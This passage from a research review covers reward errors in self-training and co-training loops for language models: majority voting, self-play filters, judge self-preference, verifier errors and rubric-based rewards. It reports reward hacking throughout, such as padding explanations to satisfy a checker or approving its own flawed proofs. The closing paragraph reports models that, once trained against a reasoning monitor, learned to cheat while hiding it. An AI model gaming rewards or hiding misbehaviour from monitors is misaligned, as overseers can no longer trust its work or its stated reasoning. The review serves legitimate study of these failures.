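With eight attempts at each problem, every method without labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Training had made the answers more alike, as Sun and colleagues also saw in their loop. An ensemble can't correct mistakes that its members share. When the ensemble's majority was wrong, the rewards it used for training were still off by about 0.5 on average.

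### When the model also writes the tasks

People supplied the problems in these experiments. In self-play, the model writes them itself, so errors can enter through the problems as well as the rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two sources of error. Qwen3-4B-Base writes a Python program and an input in one role, and predicts what the program will print in the other. A filter runs each program twice and admits the problem only if the program works and prints the same thing both times.

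The solver's reward is either 1 for matching the real output or the share of its 16 answers that agree. The task writer's reward is higher when the solver fails, judged against either the real output or the output the task writer claimed. A repeat of the experiment uses a tiny invented language in which every valid program returns one whole number. The table shows final accuracy.

| Task writer's standard | Solver's standard | Filter | Python | Invented language |
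|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

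With the filter, training was stable under every reward, even when the solver only had to agree with itself. Without it, no reward kept training stable in Python. Solvers rewarded for agreement settled on shared wrong answers. Solvers rewarded for matching real outputs also failed, because the task writer produced programs whose output changed from run to run or depended on formatting. The invented language rules out such programs, and solvers trained on it with the real-output reward stayed near their starting accuracy instead of collapsing.

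Pu and colleagues also found that, without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when the Python task writer was judged by real outputs rather than claimed ones. They suggest that cleaner tasks make agreement easier to reach. Results from the invented language support this less, since the same combination ended at 0.38 there, well above the 0.18 with claimed outputs.

When the filter admitted 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when the filter admitted 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, a broader average over several kinds of test was slightly above its starting value, so someone tracking only that average would have missed the failure.

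At a 40% leak, the filter's J is 0.6. Pu and colleagues conclude that self-play needs a J well above zero, the threshold from Rad and colleagues. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the filter's J describes decisions about tasks, while Rad and colleagues' J describes verdicts on answers.

The filter is an outside check because it runs the code, but it checks only whether a task has a definite answer. That may not be enough elsewhere, since voting collapsed on the DAPO problems even though they have definite answers. The supply of new problems may explain the difference. Late in training with the strict filter, fewer than 1% of newly written tasks entered the pool, so the solver mostly revisited old ones, as in the stable runs on 30 problems.

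### Why wrong votes can still help

Voting selects the answer a model already gives most often, yet a model trained by voting learns to solve problems on which its own majority was wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of problems. Each update changes weights that all the problems share, and a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless wrong votes on many problems push the weights in the same direction.

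Pushes in unrelated directions largely cancel. A hundred of them add up to about ten times the size of one, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times. Let R be the size of the misdirected part of an update, relative to the update that true labels would give. Then

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1) · ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1) · ρ_g)

- B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority.
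- s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the misdirected pushes and the true-label pushes.
- ρ_e and ρ_g measure how far each kind points the same way across problems, with 0 for no shared direction.

Suppose 30% of the majorities are wrong, the pushes are equal in size and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.22 in a batch of 256 and keeps shrinking as the batch grows. If the errors are as aligned as the true signal, R is 0.35 at the same batch size and stays above 0.3 however large the batch gets.

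Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same answers. In the table, 1 means the update points in the same direction as the update from true labels, 0 means the two are unrelated, and a negative value means they point in opposite directions. Values slightly above 1 come from estimation error.

| Reward, for Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Wrong rewards | Direction |
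|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same, with more flipped | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| A learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Length alone | – | −0.42 |

Mistakes that followed a rule ruined the direction, while random mistakes at the same rate left it intact. This supports Gupta and Joshi's view that the pattern of an evaluator's errors matters more than their number.

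The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems. After training with voting, it was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling without training would produce. On the full test set, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training with voting and to 84.5% after training with true labels. Training with voting mainly brought the accuracy of the model's single answers closer to what its vote could already achieve.

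The explanation requires large, varied batches, with well over about 50 problems for the model measured here. The errors must be specific to individual problems, not widespread misconceptions. The votes should come from the current model, and Wilson and colleagues expect trouble if training revisits the same problems until their errors accumulate. Errors from successive updates were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

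These conditions help explain why the early gains gave way to collapse. Rewarding "0" on every problem is an extreme case of a shared error, because every problem then pushes the weights in the same direction. Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 problems per update and saw the collapse after hundreds of updates. Neither paper tests whether larger batches would delay it.

The two papers do conflict over fixed labels, which come from the original model's votes. Wilson and colleagues found that these labels reproduced much less of the update from true labels than fresh votes did, while Shafayat and colleagues found that they trained a model about as well as fresh votes and more safely. The first result concerns individual updates and the second concerns whole training runs, so fixed labels may slow early progress but make training more stable.

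### Self-preference

When a model judges text instead of counting votes, errors may also build up through self-preference, the model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measured this tendency on conversations where people had chosen the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested, three of which undervalued their own answers.

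That figure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so a judge that was unsure rather than biased would often be right to pick it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for how well each judge can do the task. The correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant self-preference on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

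Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check to compare how often judges wrongly passed their own failed outputs and those of unrelated models. On programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures at 20 times the rate for unrelated models' failures, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so these mistakes were rare. On a test of following instructions, 11 of 12 judges wrongly passed their own failures at a higher rate, but the difference was significant for only two. A panel of five judges reduced the bias without removing it.

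The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own text, 9 disfavoured it and 3 were close to neutral. Reasoning doesn't eliminate the bias, since the two reasoning models in *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also rated their own answers too highly.

Judges may favour their own text because it is familiar. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a given model, and models tend to assign low perplexity to their own writing. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. They couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the most biased judge. Familiarity may not be the whole cause, because Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference is also related to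 how well a judge can identify its own text. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of judges' bias between languages, perplexity correlated only weakly with the judges' choices.

If every answer in a group comes from the model in training, a bonus for the model's own text raises all the scores equally and disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. A bonus for probable text doesn't cancel, because some answers are more typical of the model than others. That bonus would reinforce the more typical answers, much as a frequency-based reward does.

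Pombal and colleagues warn that self-preference could create a feedback loop in self-improving models, but they tested finished models. A literature search found no study that measured self-preference growing from one training round to the next. The nearest result is from Meta-Rewarding, where the meta-judge's bias towards high scores grew between rounds, but that is different from a bias towards the model's own text. A direct test would take a fixed set of equally good answers, some written by the model and some by others, and have the judge rescore them after each round.

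### Social bias without an evaluator

Social bias can grow across rounds even when nothing scores the text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on biographies it had written. They used no reward or selection, so the bias grew through imitation rather than self-preference.

One measure was the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised a person's profession. The gap was 13.2 after the model trained on human-written biographies. When the model then continued the openings of human biographies, the gap reached 19.4 by the fifth round. When it instead wrote new biographies from a few examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. A broader measure of social bias ended higher in both cases.

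Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before general ability declines. The first round fits this, since the gap widened while MMLU scores hardly changed. By the fifth round, general ability had declined too, with MMLU scores falling from 42% to 32% with the first method and 25% with the second.

When a single model trains on its own outputs, people can steer it towards their preferences by selecting the better ones. But *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically that this can fail when two models train on each other's outputs. Under some conditions, training one model on more human-selected text leaves it less aligned with its users' preferences in the long run.

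## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main loops. The "outside check" column lists only sources of truth that neither the generator nor the evaluator produced.

| Loop | Generator earns reward for | Evaluator earns reward for | Outside check | Weights | Updates | Observed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | High scores from itself | Nothing | Human rankings, before the loop only | Shared | Two rounds | Answers more than doubled in length |
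| Meta-Rewarding | High scores from itself | Judgments that the same model prefers | Human rankings, before the loop only | Shared | Four rounds, with the judge trained in two | Judge's scores crept upwards |
| URPO | Right answers, plus its own scores | Matching known rankings | Answers, tests and rankings throughout | Shared | Both roles together | Collapse with one base model |
| RL Tango | Right answers and approved steps | Right final verdicts | Known answers | Separate | Three generator updates to one | Verifier rejected everything |
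| CURE | Passing known tests | Tests that separate right programs from wrong | Known tests | Shared | Both roles each round | Many new tests separated programs poorly |
| Code-A1 | Passing new and stored tests | Valid tests that programs fail | Reference solutions | Separate | Both models each round | Trivial tests when only validity counted |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Verifier's grade and honest self-assessment | Experts' grades and real flaws | Expert grades | Passed between models | Verifier first, then generator | Generator approved its own flawed proofs |
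| OpenAI's prover-verifier game | Convincing solutions, right or wrong by role | Scoring right above wrong | Known answers | Separate | In turn, restarting each round | Lower accuracy |
| RLAC (biographies) | Challenged claims that are true | Challenged claims that are false | Wikipedia | Separate | Both models each round | Slightly fewer true claims than with full checking |
| EvoRubrics | Scores on generated rubrics | Rubrics that separate and improve answers | Expert rubrics | Two adapters | In turn | Narrow gains without expert rubrics |
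| ECHO | Success at the second attempt | Improvement between attempts | Scores from the environment | Separate | Both models each round | Poor results on two tasks if the critic was frozen |
| Zhou's self-judging loop | Its own approval | Nothing | None | Shared | Every iteration | 94% accepted, 20% right |
| Majority voting | Agreeing with itself | No separate evaluator | None | One model | Every update | One answer to every problem |

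### Where the outside check enters

The self-rewarding loop used outside information only once, before training, while Tango, CURE and URPO used it throughout. In DeepSeekMath-V2, this information reached the generator only through the verifier.

Some loops described as needing no labels get help from elsewhere. ZeroCoder runs the programs, and EvoRubrics without expert rubrics still uses a much larger model as its judge. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, come closer to doing without help. They train one model as both generator and verifier, and treat each problem according to how often its sampled answers agree:

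- With high agreement, the most common answer counts as correct, and the verifier trains on it too.
- With low agreement, the verifier checks the leading answers. If it accepts none of them, the method skips the problem.
- In between, the most common answer counts as correct and the verifier plays no part.

The table shows averages over six benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | Right on one attempt (%) | Right at least once in 16 (%) |
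|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 63.3 |
| Majority voting | 32.7 | 51.3 |
| Voting with the verifier | 42.5 | 70.0 |
| True labels | 45.6 | 70.2 |

These gains required no external ground truth, but they depend on the model usually being right when its answers agree. If its answers agree and are wrong, the verifier learns the same mistake.

Early in training, a wrong majority vote can still give most answers the correct reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose 12% of a model's answers agree on one wrong result, 8% are right, and the other 80% are scattered among different wrong results. Voting then gives the wrong reward to only 20% of the answers. As training makes the answers more alike, this protection disappears. In another run they cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to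 48% within about 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising.

Ground-truth labels for a small share of the problems can prevent such a collapse, depending on which problems are labeled. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, labels for 20% of the problems were enough when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

How often the loop needs correct feedback also depends on the evaluator's fault. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, alternated a faulty arithmetic checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step mostly solved the problem when the fault only made learning stall, but training needed it every second step when the fault made accuracy collapse. In most cases the model kept triggering the fault but also learned to give right answers.

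*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some responses and using the results to correct each update. This reduced reward hacking and made more answers correct in contextual bandits, a simplified setting with one decision per problem.

### Updating the evaluator

Freezing the evaluator did serious harm in Cooper, but it made little difference to RLAC's programs, and a frozen 14-billion-parameter verifier trained a good generator for Rahman and colleagues. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what repeated retraining adds. They ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" judge in place of people:

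1. The current generator, which has 410 million parameters, writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold judge picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model with 70 million parameters learns to predict those choices.
4. The generator trains against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

The gold judge also scores the generator during training. Over-optimisation is visible when the small reward model's score keeps rising but the gold score doesn't. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200). After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive at that distance. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained.

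Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided more data. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first reward model, so new examples from the current generator help even when the amount of data stays the same.

The safest way to begin each round was to return the generator to its original supervised weights, although this discarded what it had learned in earlier rounds. When the generator continued from its latest weights, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs didn't recover. OpenAI's prover-verifier game also restarts its models, while the self-rewarding and voting loops don't.

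Every round of this experiment added new labels from the gold judge, so it doesn't show that an evaluator can improve by retraining on its own verdicts. The label-free method of Li and colleagues offers some evidence that it can. Their verifier became more accurate when it trained alongside the generator, and less accurate when they froze it.

Updating the evaluator can also cause a new failure. *V1* describes an "empty solution loop", in which the verifier trains on pairs of wrong programs and earns high rewards for rejecting them. Because both roles share weights, the generator can drift towards writing empty programs, which are the easiest to reject. *V1* prevents this by training the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program.

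Retraining may also fix only the faults researchers already know about. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted wrong answers containing certain tokens. Training it on those tokens cut its average number of false acceptances in later runs from 655 to 42. But a new search found other tokens that fooled judges retrained this way 9% to 31% of the time.

### How much error training can tolerate

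Two papers from late 2026 seem to disagree about how accurate an evaluator needs to be. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using frozen language models as judges to grade answers against rubrics. Three frontier models then provided the standard for assessing both the judges and the trained generators.

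One cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, cost $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Generators trained with Gemma scored on average 1 point out of 100 below the best result for each test. The researchers chose to highlight Gemma after seeing these results, so they haven't shown that it could have been identified in advance.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the true reward can be calculated exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why a security policy allows or blocks an action. Each policy is a list of rules about ten features, such as the user's role, so a program can work out which features determine the decision. The true reward is high if the explanation cites those features and no others.

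One frozen checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when only three mattered. On new policies, the measured reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

The table compares this checker with others. The measured rewards come from the training policies, so the figure for the padded explanations differs from 0.940. For checkers with two runs, the table shows the first.

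| Frozen checker | Measured reward at the end | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| One policy rule missing | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
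| Checks only whether the features are sufficient | 1.000 | 0.667 |

The measured reward alone was a poor guide to what the model had learned. One of the best models and one of the worst both had a perfect measured reward, while the model with the highest true reward had a fairly low one. The checker with a missing rule often gave the wrong score but still tended to rank better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on the ranking.

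Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measure selection error, s, the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations. They estimate the true reward lost, compared with training on the exact reward, as

loss ≈ β · s · u

where u is the share of updates in which the answers received different rewards, so that the model had something to learn from. The constant β is 1.81 for checkers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. With s at 0.2 and u at 0.5, the estimated loss is 0.18 for an overrating checker and 0.08 for an underrating one.

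When the researchers repeated the work with different software and models, overrating again did more harm, but the losses were much smaller. The loss from the sufficiency checker was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. The formula may help rank the risks of different checkers, but it can't predict the size of the damage.

### Whether the kind of error explains the conflict

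The disagreement is partly explained by the kinds of errors judges make. On the hard medical questions, two of Plesner and colleagues' judges, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B, agreed equally well with the frontier models, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.76. The generator trained with Gemma 4 26B was among the best, but the one trained with Qwen3-8B ended up worse than before training. The Qwen3-8B judge and the 8-billion-parameter generator started as the same model, as in Zhou's loop, but Plesner and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

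Egashira and colleagues tested the point more directly. Their arithmetic checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, and learning stalled. When they changed the checker to accept wrong answers on only one side of the correct one, it made fewer mistakes, but the trained models did worse. The models apparently learned from the one-sided errors to guess consistently too high or too low.

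An evaluator's error also does more damage if the model can exploit it on many prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that reward hacking increased as a false positive became usable on more prompts. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect, which fits Wilson and colleagues' argument that errors add up through shared weights.

But the amount of error still matters. In the security task, misreading 30% of the features at random did about as much damage as rewarding padded explanations. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges on medical questions by examining the criteria they newly credited as training went on. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

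The two main papers also measured success differently. Plesner and colleagues used frontier language models, which may share blind spots with the cheap judges, so some reward hacking could have gone unnoticed. Arunkumar and colleagues could detect any gap between the measured and true rewards, but only on one narrow task.

The evaluators in both papers were frozen, so the results don't carry over directly to co-training. An audit before training describes only the evaluator's initial errors, and each later update can change them.

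### Training only on rejections

If wrongly accepting answers does the most damage, one remedy is to stop rewarding accepted answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for checkers whose rejections are much more reliable than their acceptances. A program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but 21% to 65% of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the basic tests were also wrong. When the model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but 46% of those it accepted were wrong too.

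The method makes rejected answers less likely and doesn't directly reinforce accepted ones. The reduction is larger when more of the answers to the same problem pass. If none pass, the method makes no update, because there is no evidence that the model can do better.

The table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
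|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Rejections only | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

Ordinary GRPO was much better on a single attempt, even though it used unreliable acceptances. Training on rejections kept the answers more varied, so the model solved more problems when it had many attempts. To benefit from that, a user still needs a way to pick out the right answer.

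### How strong the evaluator has to be

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trained a generator to write reasoning that leads to a given answer, and a critic to tell this reasoning from genuine reasoning by a model of the same family. A critic smaller than the generator learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It did well on held-out examples but gave the generator nothing to learn from, so Wang switched to a critic at least as large as the generator. The paper covers this in one paragraph, without figures, so it doesn't establish how large a critic needs to be.

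Small evaluators, including OpenAI's verifier and ARCO's 0.6-billion-parameter scoring model, have worked elsewhere. The reward models that Wolf and colleagues retrained had about a sixth as many parameters as the generator, although larger reward models did better.

The difference may arise because the critic's task was easier to solve by a shortcut. Small differences in style can reveal which text the generator wrote, as they did with OpenAI's helpful and sneaky provers. Reliable labels can't explain the difference, because Wang also knew which reasoning was genuine.

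A stronger evaluator isn't always better. OpenAI's verifier stopped becoming more robust when it was as large as the prover, and the larger critic in Kim and colleagues' story example gave feedback that required more than the generator could do.

The strength an evaluator needs also depends on whether the generator trains against it. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which weaker models, used as monitors, could sometimes detect a stronger model's cheating by reading its written reasoning. When the monitor's verdict became part of the training reward, the models being trained learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning.
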